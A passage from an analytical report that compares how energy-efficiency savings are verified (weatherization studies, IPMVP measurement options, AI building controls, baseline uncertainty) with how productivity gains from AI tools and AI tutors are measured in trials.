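Despite the shortfall, the energy and climate benefits exceeded the cost of the energy work in about 42 percent of the homes. The worst jobs lowered the average, so Illinois could have done considerably better by choosing homes differently.

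*Measuring the Welfare Effects of Residential Energy Efficiency Programs* (Allcott and Greenstone, 2017) found that two Wisconsin programs had delivered 58 percent of predicted savings. The study included a field experiment with 100,000 households, but according to Fowlie and colleagues, the experiment varied who had an energy audit, while the savings estimate came from a non-experimental comparison. The 58 percent is therefore weaker evidence than the size of the experiment suggests. Greenstone is also an author of the Michigan study, so the two results are less independent than they might appear.

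The shortfall extends beyond insulation and beyond the United States. Davis, Fuchs and Gertler (2014) evaluated a program in Mexico that replaced old household appliances, and Fowlie and colleagues list it among the programs with low realization rates. Burlig, Knittel and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning from Schools about Energy Efficiency*, report realization rates of 25 to 58 percent for recent household studies, including the Mexican one.

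Burlig and colleagues studied 1,931 public schools in California, including 910 that made subsidized upgrades between 2008 and 2014, mainly to lighting, heating and cooling. The expected savings came from a state database of standard values. Using hourly meter data, they built a separate prediction model for each school and estimated that the upgrades delivered 60 percent of the expected savings. Their estimates ranged from 52 to 98 percent under different specifications. Conventional regressions on the same data gave estimates from 12 to 86 percent.

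The estimate also changed a great deal between drafts. Burlig and colleagues first reported 24 percent, then 53 percent in a later draft of *Machine Learning from Schools about Energy Efficiency* and 78 percent in the April 2019 version. One likely reason is that the expected savings were only about 5 percent of a treated school's electricity use, so even a small error in the baseline could change the estimate considerably. The published figure of 60 percent supports the view that the upgrades saved less than expected, but it would be unwise to rely on the exact number.

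Most studies of home upgrades also cover only a year or two around the work. McCoy's *Further bridging the energy efficiency gap* followed savings for longer and found that they eroded faster in more deprived areas, in some cases halving within six years. Fowlie and colleagues assumed constant savings over the life of the equipment, so if Michigan's savings faded in the same way, the program's return was even lower than they estimated.

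### Why the savings fell short

Fowlie and colleagues thought the most likely cause in Michigan was the software, NEAT. Its estimates of how much gas the homes used before the work were more than 25 percent too high. Such an error inflates the projected saving even if the projected percentage cut is right. If a home uses 80 units of gas but NEAT estimates 100, a 46 percent cut appears to save 46 units when it would really save about 37. But this explains only part of the gap, since NEAT projected an average gas cut of 46 percent and the measured cut was about 20 percent. NEAT must also have overestimated how much the work would improve the homes.

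Christensen and colleagues tried to work out how much each cause contributed in Illinois. They calculated how far the gap between projected and measured savings would shrink if one thing had been different:

| Hypothetical change | Reduction in the shortfall |
|---|---|
| No link between spending on five major measures and the shortfall | 41% (range 24 to 57) |
| All contractors as good as the 95th percentile | 43% (range 28 to 57) |
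| All contractors as good as the 90th percentile | 32% |
| All contractors as good as the 75th percentile | 16% |
| Homes kept 0.4°F cooler after the work | 6% |

The first row estimates the bias in the engineering model. Wall insulation accounted for most of it. In homes where the program had spent more than $300 on the walls, the shortfall was 13 to 20 percentage points larger than in comparable homes without wall insulation. Projected savings from new furnaces were slightly too low. A model that overrates wall insulation and underrates furnaces can also rank them in the wrong order, which weakens the defense that audit software only has to rank measures.

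To estimate the effect of workmanship, the economists compared 97 contractors. A contractor may do well in one year because the homes were easy, so the economists used each contractor's results from the previous year to predict performance in the current one. Differences that persisted were more likely to reflect skill. Differences in skill need not conflict with the Michigan finding that contractors' experience made no difference, because an experienced contractor can still do poor work.

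Christensen and colleagues estimated the 41, 43 and 6 percent separately and describe each as an upper limit because the causes can overlap, so the figures cannot be added to explain 90 percent of the shortfall. For instance, if contractors often leave gaps in wall insulation, the same lost savings may count as a modeling error in the first estimate and as poor workmanship in the second. The economists checked this overlap and found it small, but they could not rule out others. The 43 percent for workmanship uses the top 5 percent of contractors as its benchmark, and few programs could hire only from that group. It falls to 16 percent if the benchmark is a contractor at the 75th percentile. Christensen and colleagues (2023) kept the three main estimates, and the words "up to" for model bias, in the journal version.

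The last row of the table concerns rebound. Once a home costs less to heat, its occupants may turn up the thermostat. Christensen and colleagues had no indoor temperatures for Illinois, so they relied on earlier research in 35 states that found an average rise of 0.3°F after weatherization. In Michigan, surveyors measured the air temperature in 688 homes on cold days. Weatherized homes were about 0.6°F warmer, a difference that could be due to chance, but their thermostats were set about 0.6°F lower. Fowlie and colleagues calculated that this much extra warmth was worth less than $2 a year to a household. Rebound was therefore too small to explain much of the shortfall in either state.

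Burlig and colleagues cite a study of energy audits in Indian manufacturing firms (Ryan, 2018), in which treated firms used 9.5 percent more electricity. In *Are Residential Energy Efficiency Upgrades Effective?*, Chuang, Delmas and Pincetl (2021) analyzed the bills of more than 11 million households in Southern California. Upgrades cut electricity use by 4 percent on average, but some types raised concerns about rebound.

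### Utility projects checked one by one

Utilities in California also pay for custom projects, such as new controls for a particular office building, whose savings engineers estimate case by case. Evaluators working for the state's utility regulator visited sites, took measurements and recalculated the claims. For 2010 to 2012, they checked 429 commercial, industrial and agricultural projects. Lutz and Pagadala, in *Discrepancy, What Discrepancy?*, analyzed the 157 commercial ones and found a median realization rate of 52 percent. The rate varied widely with the type of project:

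| Main type of work | Projects | Median realization rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boilers | 6 | 88% |
| Whole buildings, typically new | 19 | 69% |
| Fans, pumps and other heating or cooling equipment | 21 | 66% |
| Chillers | 15 | 63% |
| Heating and cooling controls | 29 | 45% |
| Adjusting control systems | 9 | 41% |
| Variable-speed drives for motors | 14 | 38% |

Some of these groups are very small, but the pattern is plausible. An efficient boiler uses less gas whenever it runs, while controls and variable-speed drives save energy only if people run the building in a certain way, which the engineer has to predict.

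Operating conditions and baselines caused the largest differences between claimed and evaluated savings. Some claims for new buildings assumed more occupants than the evaluators found. Other claims used the old equipment as the baseline when the owner would have had to replace it anyway. Suppose a building's old lighting draws 100 kilowatts, standard new lighting would draw 70, and the subsidized system draws 60. The project saves 40 kilowatts compared with the old lighting. But if the old lighting was about to fail, the project saves only 10, because the owner would have installed the standard system without the subsidy.

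Corrections did not always lower the savings. In one group of projects, correcting the baselines raised electricity savings by 17 percent of the entire commercial claim, mainly because of a single large project. Lutz and Tirumalashetty, in *Measure by Measure*, reviewed 129 projects from 2006 to 2008 and found that about 35 percent had saved more than the utilities claimed. In another 6 percent, the main problem was that the new equipment did not work or the customer no longer used it. One manufacturer went back to its old cooling settings to avoid any risk of ill effects.

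Evaluators assigned these causes using engineering judgment, usually after a site visit, whereas the Illinois economists inferred theirs from statistical patterns. Both methods can go wrong, but both groups found that inaccurate assumptions about the building and its use mattered a great deal, even though the software, customers and types of equipment were different.

### Where the projections held up

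*Energy Efficiency Delivers Lower than Expected Savings*, from the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, where some of the Michigan research originated, lists nine evaluations of programs in the United States and Mexico, with a highest realization rate of 63 percent. It omits some more favorable results. Christensen and colleagues cite 73 percent for insulation and air sealing in a Massachusetts program. Burlig and colleagues cite an evaluation of commercial lighting in California with a rate close to 100 percent. They also cite a study by Blonz (2019) in which replacement refrigerators saved about as much as engineers had predicted when contractors followed the program's rules. Savings from lighting and refrigerators should be easier to predict than those from insulating an old house, because a refrigerator runs all day in any household and an engineer who knows a lamp's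 wattage needs only its hours of use.

A program with a low realization rate can still be worthwhile. ACEEE's review of programs in nine states put their average cost at 3.7 cents per kWh saved, less than half the cost of electricity from a new power plant. If the programs had really saved only half as much, they would have cost 7.4 cents per kWh saved, still slightly less than electricity from the new plant. Michigan's program did not have this margin for a shortfall in savings.

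An energy service company that guarantees a saving in a performance contract can meet the guarantee without matching its forecast. If it expects to save 100 MWh and guarantees 80, it can meet the guarantee with a realization rate of 80 percent. Meeting a guarantee therefore does not prove that projections can be reliable, although performance contracts are sometimes offered as proof of this. A contractor's own report that it met the guarantee is also weaker evidence than a comparison by someone with no stake in the result, even if both follow the same protocol.

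### Which causes could affect AI

NEAT overestimated how much gas homes used, much as Claude tended to overestimate how long software tasks take without AI. Energy programs can reduce the error by adjusting the software to each home's past bills. Kushler cites a New York study in which this and other steps raised the accuracy of savings estimates from 60 to 90 percent. An employer could adjust estimates of time saved in the same way, using records of how long tasks took before it introduced AI, but many lack them, whereas nearly every house has old energy bills.

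Evaluations of AI can also use the wrong baseline. If translators already used ordinary translation software, a company that compares an AI tool with translation entirely by hand makes the same mistake as a building owner who measures energy savings against lighting that was about to fail.

AI tools probably resemble building controls more than boilers, because their savings depend on what people do with them. An unused Copilot licence saves nothing, and staff who distrust a tool can return to their old methods as easily as the manufacturer returned to its old cooling settings. Forecasts that assume steady use would therefore tend to be too high.

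Workmanship matters for AI systems as it does for insulation, but the comparison is only partial. Someone has to set up an AI system well, connect it to the right documents and train the staff, and some teams will do this better than others. An evaluator could borrow the Illinois method and test whether the teams that gained most in one period also did so in the next. But insulation works without any skill from the occupants, while an AI system's results also depend on its users, who may improve with practice. A disappointing first month is therefore weaker evidence of the eventual saving than a disappointing first winter is for a house.

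The small rebound in heating is a poor guide to AI. People want a warm house, but few want it much warmer than before, so they use up only some of the saving. There is no similar limit on how many drafts, images or lines of code an office can produce when AI makes them easier to produce. In the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, staff already recorded extra tasks that they did only because they had Copilot. The Indian factories may be a better comparison than the Michigan homes, because a business can respond to lower costs by producing more.

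Other causes are specific to buildings. An auditor cannot see inside a finished wall and may misjudge how much insulation it already contains, a problem with no real equivalent in a software trial. Buildings also change slowly, so once Illinois has found that its model overestimates the savings from wall insulation, it can correct the projections for next year's homes. A similar correction for an AI tool may be out of date by then because the tool itself can change, as Copilot did during the UK trial.

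## Measuring one task or system: retrofit isolation and controlled trials

Many of the projections that failed in homes and offices relied on assumptions about how people would use the equipment. Engineers can replace some of those assumptions with measurements by metering only the system that changed, which EVO calls retrofit isolation. This method suits projects whose savings are too small to detect on the main meter, and contracts in which the installer is responsible only for certain equipment. The closest equivalent in AI research is a trial that compares people's work on one kind of task with and without an AI system.

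### Measuring one parameter or all of them

Under Option A of the protocol, engineers measure the key parameter and estimate the others. For new lamps in a warehouse, the formula is

saving = hours of use × (old power − new power)

If a meter shows that a warehouse's lighting circuit now draws 6 kilowatts instead of 10, and the lights are scheduled to be on for 3,000 hours a year, the saving is 12,000 kWh a year.

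In its 2020 working draft, EVO tells engineers to document where each estimate comes from, including the 3,000 hours here, and to calculate how much a plausible error in it would change the saving. Unlike with deemed savings, they must measure the key parameter on site before and after the change, and a manufacturer's rating doesn't count as a measurement. They must also reinspect the equipment from time to time. If the warehouse lights might be on for only 2,000 hours, the saving could be as low as 8,000 kWh, and the engineer should probably measure the hours too.

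Option B requires measuring every relevant quantity inside the boundary, and the saving is the energy used before minus the energy used after. It is safer when a project changes both power and hours. Suppose the warehouse owner also installs motion sensors, which reduce the hours from 3,000 to 2,500. The saving is now (3,000 × 10) − (2,500 × 6) = 15,000 kWh. The Option A formula uses only one figure for hours, so it would give either 12,000 or 10,000 kWh. EVO's example is a pump motor with a new variable-speed drive. Engineers meter the motor for a week beforehand to confirm that its load is constant, then leave the meter in place afterwards because the drive makes the load vary.

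The same formula works for time saved with AI. Suppose an employee does 40 tasks a week, and timed tests show that an AI tool cuts each one from 30 minutes to 24:

40 × (30 − 24) = 240 minutes, or 4 hours a week

If only 15 of the tasks suit the tool, the saving is 1.5 hours rather than four, even though the timing was accurate. An error of one minute in the time saved per task would change the four-hour figure only to 3 hours 20 minutes or 4 hours 40 minutes. The number of suitable tasks affects the estimate much more and hasn't been measured, so the employer should start by counting them.

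However, EVO lets the parties to a contract estimate factors that the contractor cannot control. An AI vendor could therefore argue that it is responsible for the minutes saved per task, and the employer for how often staff use the tool. That may divide the risk fairly, but multiplying the vendor's six minutes by 40 still wouldn't give the employer's saving.

Under Option B, the employer would time all 40 tasks before and after introducing the tool, which would also reveal losses that the simple formula leaves out. If staff try the tool on the 25 unsuitable tasks and lose three minutes on each before giving up, the weekly saving is 90 − 75 = 15 minutes. Someone who saw only the 40 uses in a usage log could conclude that the tool was a great success. EVO accepts a proxy, such as a fan controller's signal in place of the fan's power, only after on-site measurements have shown how the two are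 related. An employer who wants to use the number of AI sessions as a proxy for hours saved should likewise have to measure how sessions relate to hours saved.

### Switching the measure on and off

Engineers can turn a control program off, so they can compare it with the old controls using current measurements instead of last year's bills. Asked which option suited a new algorithm for heating apartment blocks, EVO recommended Option B with an on/off test and stressed that conditions such as the heating load must be the same in the on and off periods.

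EVO also says that each period must be long enough for the system to run stably. Together, the tests should cover the normal range of operation, which may mean repeating them in different seasons or at different production rates. The boundary must be narrow enough for the meter to show a clear difference when someone turns the measure on or off. EVO warns that people can turn off such a measure by accident or on purpose after the test, so a good result doesn't guarantee that the savings will last.

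Statisticians have developed a more formal version, the switchback experiment. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) describes it as assigning an entire system to treatment or control over successive blocks of time. Ride-hailing companies can test prices this way, since charging two prices in one city at the same time would distort both results. The main difficulty is carry-over. Just after a price change, drivers are still positioned in response to the old price, so the first results partly reflect it.

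Carry-over can bias the result in either direction. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) gives the example of an optimized dispatch strategy that leaves workers well positioned. A simpler strategy that runs next starts with workers in those positions and performs better than it otherwise would, so the experiment can severely underestimate the benefit of the optimized one.

In heating trials, carry-over can make a controller that saves nothing appear to save energy. Suppose a building normally needs 100 kWh of heat a day. A new controller lets the rooms cool slightly and uses only 90, because the walls release stored heat. The next day the old controller has to warm the walls again, so it uses 110. The building has used 200 kWh over the two days, the same as it would have without the new controller, but comparing the two days suggests a saving of 18 percent.

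Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers that tested advanced heating and cooling controls in real buildings or laboratories. In homes, the average cut in energy costs was 57 percent in tests shorter than a week and 22 percent in longer ones. The reviewers suspect that stored heat explains much of the difference. Because its effect usually fades within a few days, they recommend testing for at least seven days and ideally for a month or more. Selective publication could produce a similar pattern, because short tests give more extreme results and impressive results are easier to publish.

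### AI controls for cooling

The best-known claim about AI controls comes from Google's data centers. In *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, Evans and Gao (2016) announced that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling by "up to 40 percent". DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had trained neural networks on past sensor readings to predict how efficiently a data center would run under different settings, and the system then recommended settings. Evans and Gao illustrated the result with a chart of one typical day, on which efficiency improved when the recommendations were turned on and worsened when they were turned off.

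In this on/off test, the clear changes when the system was switched on and off are good evidence that it had an effect. But one day of data is not enough to tell how much it would save over a year. The size of the effect is also somewhat unclear, because the announcement describes it as "up to 40 percent" near the top and "consistently" 40 percent further down.

The percentage saved also depends on the measurement boundary. Evans and Gao equate the 40 percent cut in cooling energy with a 15 percent cut in overhead, the energy a data center uses for anything other than computing. If a site uses 100 units of energy for computing and 20 for overhead, including 7.5 for cooling, a 40 percent cut in cooling energy saves 3 units. That is 15 percent of the overhead but only 2.5 percent of the site's total.

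Two years later, Google let the AI system control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reported average savings of around 30 percent, up from 12 percent at launch nine months earlier. This time the baseline was the sites' historical performance. The measure, kilowatts per ton of cooling, corrects for how much cooling the sites needed but not for the weather, and each ton takes less energy to produce when it is cold outside. An operator quoted in the announcement praised the AI for taking advantage of winter conditions. Other improvements to the sites since the baseline period could also have raised the figure. The 30 percent is therefore harder to interpret than the 2016 result, although it covers a much longer period.

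DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane later ran a better test on two cooling plants outside Google. One served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the AI system, which learned from operating data to choose the settings that would use the least energy. The AI and Trane's conventional rule-based controls ran each plant on alternate days for three months. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every day of the week. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover, then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Under AI control, the campus plant used 9 percent less energy and the plant at the complex used 13 percent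 less.

Two hours is short compared with the days that stored heat can take to settle. This was probably less of a problem here than in a heating test, because the AI controlled the plant that produced cold water and had to stay within the building managers' comfort limits, so it had little room to let the buildings warm up.

The season is a greater concern. The AI's savings were largest in cool weather and at low loads, because equipment running near capacity leaves little to optimize. Results for one site cover only July to November, so savings over a full year could differ. Savings also grew during the test, and Luo and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the AI's learning, software fixes, or easier conditions in autumn.

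Before the trial, engineers had tuned the conventional controls to prepare the buildings for AI. Luo and colleagues point out that the AI would probably save more compared with an average plant. But part of that larger saving would come from the tuning, which an owner can buy without the AI.

This trial is stronger evidence for reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, than Google's better-known claims. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the trial's two experiments but excludes Google's data centers because no public primary source establishes that reinforcement learning ran them. The survey describes the trial's evidence as two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

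Results of this size are fairly typical of careful tests. Khabbazi and colleagues excluded tests that used a simulated baseline, covered only a small part of a building, lasted less than a week or were incompletely reported, which left 53 of 206. Average energy savings, weighted by the length of each test, were 15 percent in commercial buildings and 22 percent in homes, with individual results from −0.4 to 60.4 percent. Only 9 percent of the papers in the full review gave confidence intervals, so readers often cannot tell whether a 10 percent saving is distinguishable from zero.

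More recent results are mixed. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports cooling energy savings of 14 to 21 percent in a working data center, from experiments totaling 2,000 hours. Cooling typically takes 30 to 40 percent of a data center's energy, so this would be about 4 to 8 percent of the total. In September 2026, GSA, the agency that manages US federal buildings, published an evaluation of control software that saved 4 percent in an already efficient building. In an earlier evaluation of machine-learning controls, GSA estimated savings of 5 to 11 percent of whole-building energy, but the evaluators had to model the savings because the pandemic had disrupted the building's use.

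Vendors also use models when a direct test might have been possible. *Physics-Infused Retrofit Isolation Measurement and Verification for AI-driven Energy Application* (Behjat, Shen and colleagues, 2024), written by a team from the software company Nantum AI, estimated that the company's controls saved 8 percent in a San Francisco building, worth about 9,200 dollars a year. More than half of the estimated savings came from starting the cooling and ventilation at better times. The team describes the method as Option A, but during the savings period they measured electricity use only with the controls running and used a model to estimate the use without them. Since the controls set when equipment starts and stops, the owner could have gone back to the old schedule on some days and compared the electricity use.

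| Test | Comparison | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Google data center, Evans and Gao | Recommendations off, shown for one day | 40% of cooling energy |
| Google data centers, Gamble and Gao | Historical performance | About 30%, per ton of cooling |
| Campus cooling plant, Luo and colleagues | Tuned conventional controls on alternate days | 9% of plant energy |
| Mixed-use complex, Luo and colleagues | Tuned conventional controls on alternate days | 13% of plant energy |
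| San Francisco building, Behjat and colleagues | Modeled use without the controls | 8% |

The systems and sites in the table differ too much to prove that better tests yield lower savings estimates. But a buyer who expects to save 40 percent because of the Google announcement is likely to be disappointed. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment, and that researchers who build accurate forecasting models rarely report how much energy the forecasts saved. More field data should come from Wisconsin, where an efficiency program has been testing two AI platforms in commercial buildings since June 2026, according to Focus on Energy's *AI-Enabled HVAC Controls Field Study*.

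### Smart thermostats

Smart thermostats bring similar controls into homes, where occupants can override them. The manufacturer Nest Labs reported in *Energy Savings from the Nest Learning Thermostat* (2015) that its product saved about 10 to 12 percent of heating energy and 15 percent of cooling energy. These figures came from comparing energy bills before and after installation, so they may include savings from other steps that buyers took to use less energy.

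Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022), in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, avoided that problem by installing smart thermostats in a random selection of homes. In 18 months of detailed electricity and gas data, they found little evidence that the thermostats meaningfully affected energy use. Engineering models had predicted savings by assuming that people would keep the efficient settings, but the thermostats' records suggested that occupants' adjustments had offset those savings.

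A more sophisticated algorithm can still save energy in a home whose occupants cooperate. Mulayim (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested two controllers for a month each in one occupied house in a cold climate. After adjustment for the weather, reinforcement learning cut the heat pump's energy use by 20.9 percent (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 38.3). Model predictive control, which plans ahead using a model of the house, cut it by 18.1 percent (4.4 to 30.9). The intervals overlap so much that the test could not show which controller was better.

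The house test compared the algorithms with a constant temperature setting, so a family that already turns the heating down at night would probably save less. The test mainly shows what the algorithms can do. A utility deciding whether to subsidize thermostats needs evidence like that from the randomized trial, which shows what happened when ordinary households received a product.

### Timing programmers with and without AI

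On/off tests are harder to run with people than with cooling plants, but researchers can randomly decide which tasks people may do with AI. METR did this in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing errors and adding features, and METR randomly assigned each to be done with or without AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a programming tool, with Claude models from early 2025.

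The programmers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20 percent. Tasks with AI actually took 19 percent longer than tasks without it.

Because the same programmers worked under both conditions, differences in skill between them could not explain the result. Their expectations are also an unlikely explanation. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who run trials of AI's effects on people. Several noted that participants always know whether they are using AI, so their beliefs about it can affect how they work. But the participants in METR's trial expected AI to speed them up, which should have made AI look better.

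In the control condition, the programmers worked without AI but still had their usual tools and years of experience with the code, so they needed less help than newcomers would. A trial with people who had never seen the code might have found a gain. METR also counted the time spent prompting the AI and checking and correcting its output. The programmers accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, so a test that stopped timing once the AI had written code would have missed much of the work.

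The 19 percent slowdown no longer applies to current tools, and METR's 2026 follow-up pointed towards a speedup. The trial still shows that experienced people can be wrong about even the direction of an effect on their own work.

Changing the control condition changes what a trial measures. Some trials give the control group access to human experts, according to Paskov and colleagues. One of their interviewees pointed out that programmers already had automatic code completion before the programming assistant Copilot arrived, so a trial that took it away from the control group would overstate Copilot's effect. Another expert expected complete novices to gain little from AI at first but possibly much more after six months of practice, so a trial that starts too early can underestimate the effect.

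### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomized trials reported in 2026 show how much the comparison matters in education. In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of teacher-led use of Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026). If scores are normally distributed, this would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Google DeepMind equates the gain with more than a year of typical progress. Stronger students gained the most.

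That is a large effect for eight weeks, but it is the effect of a program that combines a teacher with an AI tutor. Some of the gain over ordinary lessons might also come from extra time on mathematics or the novelty of the sessions. To isolate the AI's effect, researchers would need a comparison group that had equally long teacher-led sessions with conventional exercises. A school system deciding whether to adopt the whole program may not need to know the AI's separate effect, but a ministry choosing between an AI tutor and cheaper software does.

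Oreopoulos and Low (2026) came closer to isolating the AI's effect in *One Click Away*, a study of 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students who used the learning website Khan Academy made similar, small gains with or without access to an AI tutor. Comparing only the AI version with ordinary teaching could have led researchers to attribute the website's gains to the tutor. Students seldom used the tutor, so the result shows that offering it added little, but does not show how much it would help students who used it regularly.

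The third trial, reported in Liu and colleagues' *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026), found harm in classes taught by 30 instructors at a US university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. This comparison removes differences between subjects such as chemistry and history. But if students in sections without the tutor used commercial chatbots, the trial measured the effect of adding this tutor where AI was already available, not the effect of AI compared with none.

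The students' ages, the teacher's role, the amount of use and the comparison all differed, so an average of the three results would not describe any of these schools.

### Effects outside the boundary

The main weakness of measuring one task or system is that it can miss effects the intervention may have elsewhere. In the commercial buildings that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed, advanced controls saved an average of 27 percent when they covered only part of a building but 13 percent when they covered all of it. The likely reason is heat flow between rooms. If a controller lets one empty office cool in winter, heat leaks into it from the office next door, which then needs more heating. A meter on the first office records the saving but not the extra use. Researchers may also have chosen rooms where the controls had the most to gain, so heat flow may not explain the whole difference.

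A wider boundary solves some of these problems. In the trial with Trane, the AI sometimes ran the cooling towers harder to supply the chillers with colder water, which used more power in the towers but saved even more in the chillers. Metering only the chillers would have overstated the saving, and metering only the towers would have shown a loss. Luo and colleagues avoided both errors by measuring the whole plant. Zhan and colleagues dealt with a similar issue when training their system, which controlled the fans and water valves in a server room. Using more cold water there can save fan power but give the chillers elsewhere more work, so they included a penalty for opening the valves.

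In office work, checking is probably the most common effect outside the boundary. The employee in the earlier example, with 15 suitable tasks, saves 90 minutes a week. If a manager now needs four extra minutes to check each document, that takes up 60 of those minutes. If one document a week also contains an error that takes a colleague 45 minutes to find and fix, the organization loses 15 minutes a week overall, even though the employee's own saving is real.

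EVO doesn't require an estimate of such an effect if the boundary can be expanded to include it. Review time is easy to include, because an employer can time the manager as well as the employee. Errors are harder to include, since they may surface months later in another department. Grading a random sample of the finished work would catch some of them early, as the Department for Business and Trade's marking of slides did.

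Effects outside the boundary can also be beneficial. Someone who learns a better method from an AI system may teach it to a colleague in the control group. If the colleague improves too, the trial underestimates the benefit. Paskov and colleagues report that such spillovers are a particular risk in classrooms and workplaces, where people share what they learn. The experts suggested separating the groups or scheduling them at different times. This protects the comparison but makes the setting less like a normal workplace.

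The cost of setting up and maintaining a system is also often left outside the measurement boundary. Only 13 of the 104 papers on building controls reported anything about these costs. In one commercial building, researchers spent 239 person-days preparing and deploying the controls, labor that a percentage of energy saved doesn't include. Measuring the savings can also cost more than the control hardware. Another team paid 975 dollars for the hardware that ran its controls and 7,330 dollars for the instruments that measured the savings.

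An improvement in one task or system may not show up in the total, even if it is measured accurately. EVO warns that savings found through retrofit isolation may not be apparent in the utility bill, which also includes the effects of every other change in the building. Similarly, if an employee saves 90 minutes on reports and spends them in meetings, the team may not produce any more than before.

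## Measuring a whole building, company or labor market

A building's owner pays for all the energy the building uses, and a company pays its staff for whole days rather than single tasks, so both may want to measure the total. Energy engineers do this under Option C of the IPMVP, which uses readings from a site's main meter before and after a project. The total includes side effects that a meter on one system would miss, but it also includes every unrelated change at the site, and these changes can hide a small saving.

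### Building a baseline from the main meter

As with the office building that got new cooling controls, engineers fit a model to at least a year of meter readings from before the project. They use the model to predict how much energy the building would have used without the project under the later period's conditions, then subtract the metered consumption.

EVO recommends baselines that cover complete years, because nine or thirteen months of data would give some seasons too much weight. The variables in the model depend on the site. Outdoor temperature is the main one for many buildings, but a model may include the tonnes a factory produced, the rooms a hotel filled or the meals a restaurant sold.

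*Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings* (Gondian and Thiery, 2026) describes a common model for daily meter readings. The model adds a constant base load, an amount for each degree below a heating threshold and an amount for each degree above a cooling threshold. Suppose a building has a base load of 2,000 kWh a day and needs 100 kWh more for each degree below 16°C. On a day that averages 6°C, the model predicts 3,000 kWh. If the meter reads 2,700 kWh after the owner has added insulation, the saving that day is 300 kWh. Engineers add up these daily differences over the year, including the negative ones.

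The prediction is reliable only under conditions similar to those in the baseline data. *Site-Level NMEC Technical Guidance* (Granderson, Gruendling and colleagues, 2019), written for California's utility regulator, warns that a model fitted to temperatures between 50 and 75°F may fail at 90°F. It cites Guideline 14, a standard from the engineering society ASHRAE, which allows conditions to go no more than 10 percent above the highest baseline value or below the lowest. A company would have the same problem if its orders doubled after it introduced AI, because its records could not show how staff would have handled that workload without AI.

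### The typical error of a baseline

Even a good model misses most months by a little. Engineers summarize these misses with the coefficient of variation of the root mean squared error, or CV(RMSE), which is the model's typical error as a share of average use:

CV(RMSE) = √(average of (metered − predicted)²) ÷ average metered use

In an example from the California guidance, a building uses about 406,000 units of energy in an average month. The model is almost exactly right in the first month and about 25,600 units too low in the fourth. Squaring the twelve monthly errors, averaging the squares and taking the square root gives about 13,000 units. Dividing that by average monthly use gives a CV(RMSE) of 3.2 percent. Large errors get extra weight because they are squared.

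The guidance sets a target of less than 25 percent for CV(RMSE). Its other checks are that the errors nearly cancel over the whole period and that the model explains at least 70 percent of the variation in energy use. The last check matters because a model can have a low CV(RMSE) and still explain little of the variation. One monthly model in the guidance has a CV(RMSE) of only 3.7 percent but explains just 21 percent of the variation. The building's energy use hardly changed from month to month, so almost any model would have predicted it closely, and this one captured little of the effect of weather.

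### Why monthly bills rarely reveal savings under 10 percent

EVO's rule of thumb is that, with monthly data, savings must usually exceed 10 percent of baseline use before anyone can confidently tell them apart from unexplained variation. A formula in Guideline 14 shows where such a threshold comes from. If the errors in different months are unrelated, the uncertainty as a share of the saving is

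t × 1.26 × CV(RMSE) × √((n + 2) ÷ (n × m)) ÷ F

Here n is the number of readings before the project, m is the number afterwards, and F is the saving as a share of predicted use. The factor t depends on the level of confidence, and is about 1.81 for 90 percent confidence and a two-parameter model fitted to 12 readings.

With 12 months before and after, a CV(RMSE) of 10 percent and a saving of 10 percent, the formula gives

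1.81 × 1.26 × 0.10 × √(14 ÷ 144) ÷ 0.10 = 0.71

The uncertainty is plus or minus 71 percent of the saving, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 17 percent of the building's energy use. A saving twice as large halves the relative uncertainty, as does a model with half the error:

| Saving | Uncertainty with a CV(RMSE) of 10% | Uncertainty with a CV(RMSE) of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | ±142% | ±71% |
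| 10% | ±71% | ±36% |
| 20% | ±36% | ±18% |

In the top left case, the range extends below zero, so the owner could not tell whether the project had saved or wasted energy. With a CV(RMSE) of 10 percent, the smallest saving that can be distinguished from zero is about 7 percent. The office building with new cooling controls saved 150 MWh out of a predicted 1,050, which would be above that minimum, but its owner should report the saving as 150 plus or minus 75 MWh.

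The 10 percent rule is therefore only a rough guide. Analysts could detect a much smaller saving in a building as predictable as the one with a 3.2 percent error. A second year of monthly readings after the project would also help, reducing the 71 percent to about 50 percent.

### What hourly data and machine learning add

Smart meters record energy use every hour or every 15 minutes, which gives engineers thousands of readings a year instead of twelve. EVO accepts that these readings can reveal savings below 10 percent. But they contain less information than the same number of independent readings would. If a building uses more energy than predicted on Monday because a tenant is holding an event, it will probably do so on Tuesday too. Statisticians call this link between successive errors autocorrelation.

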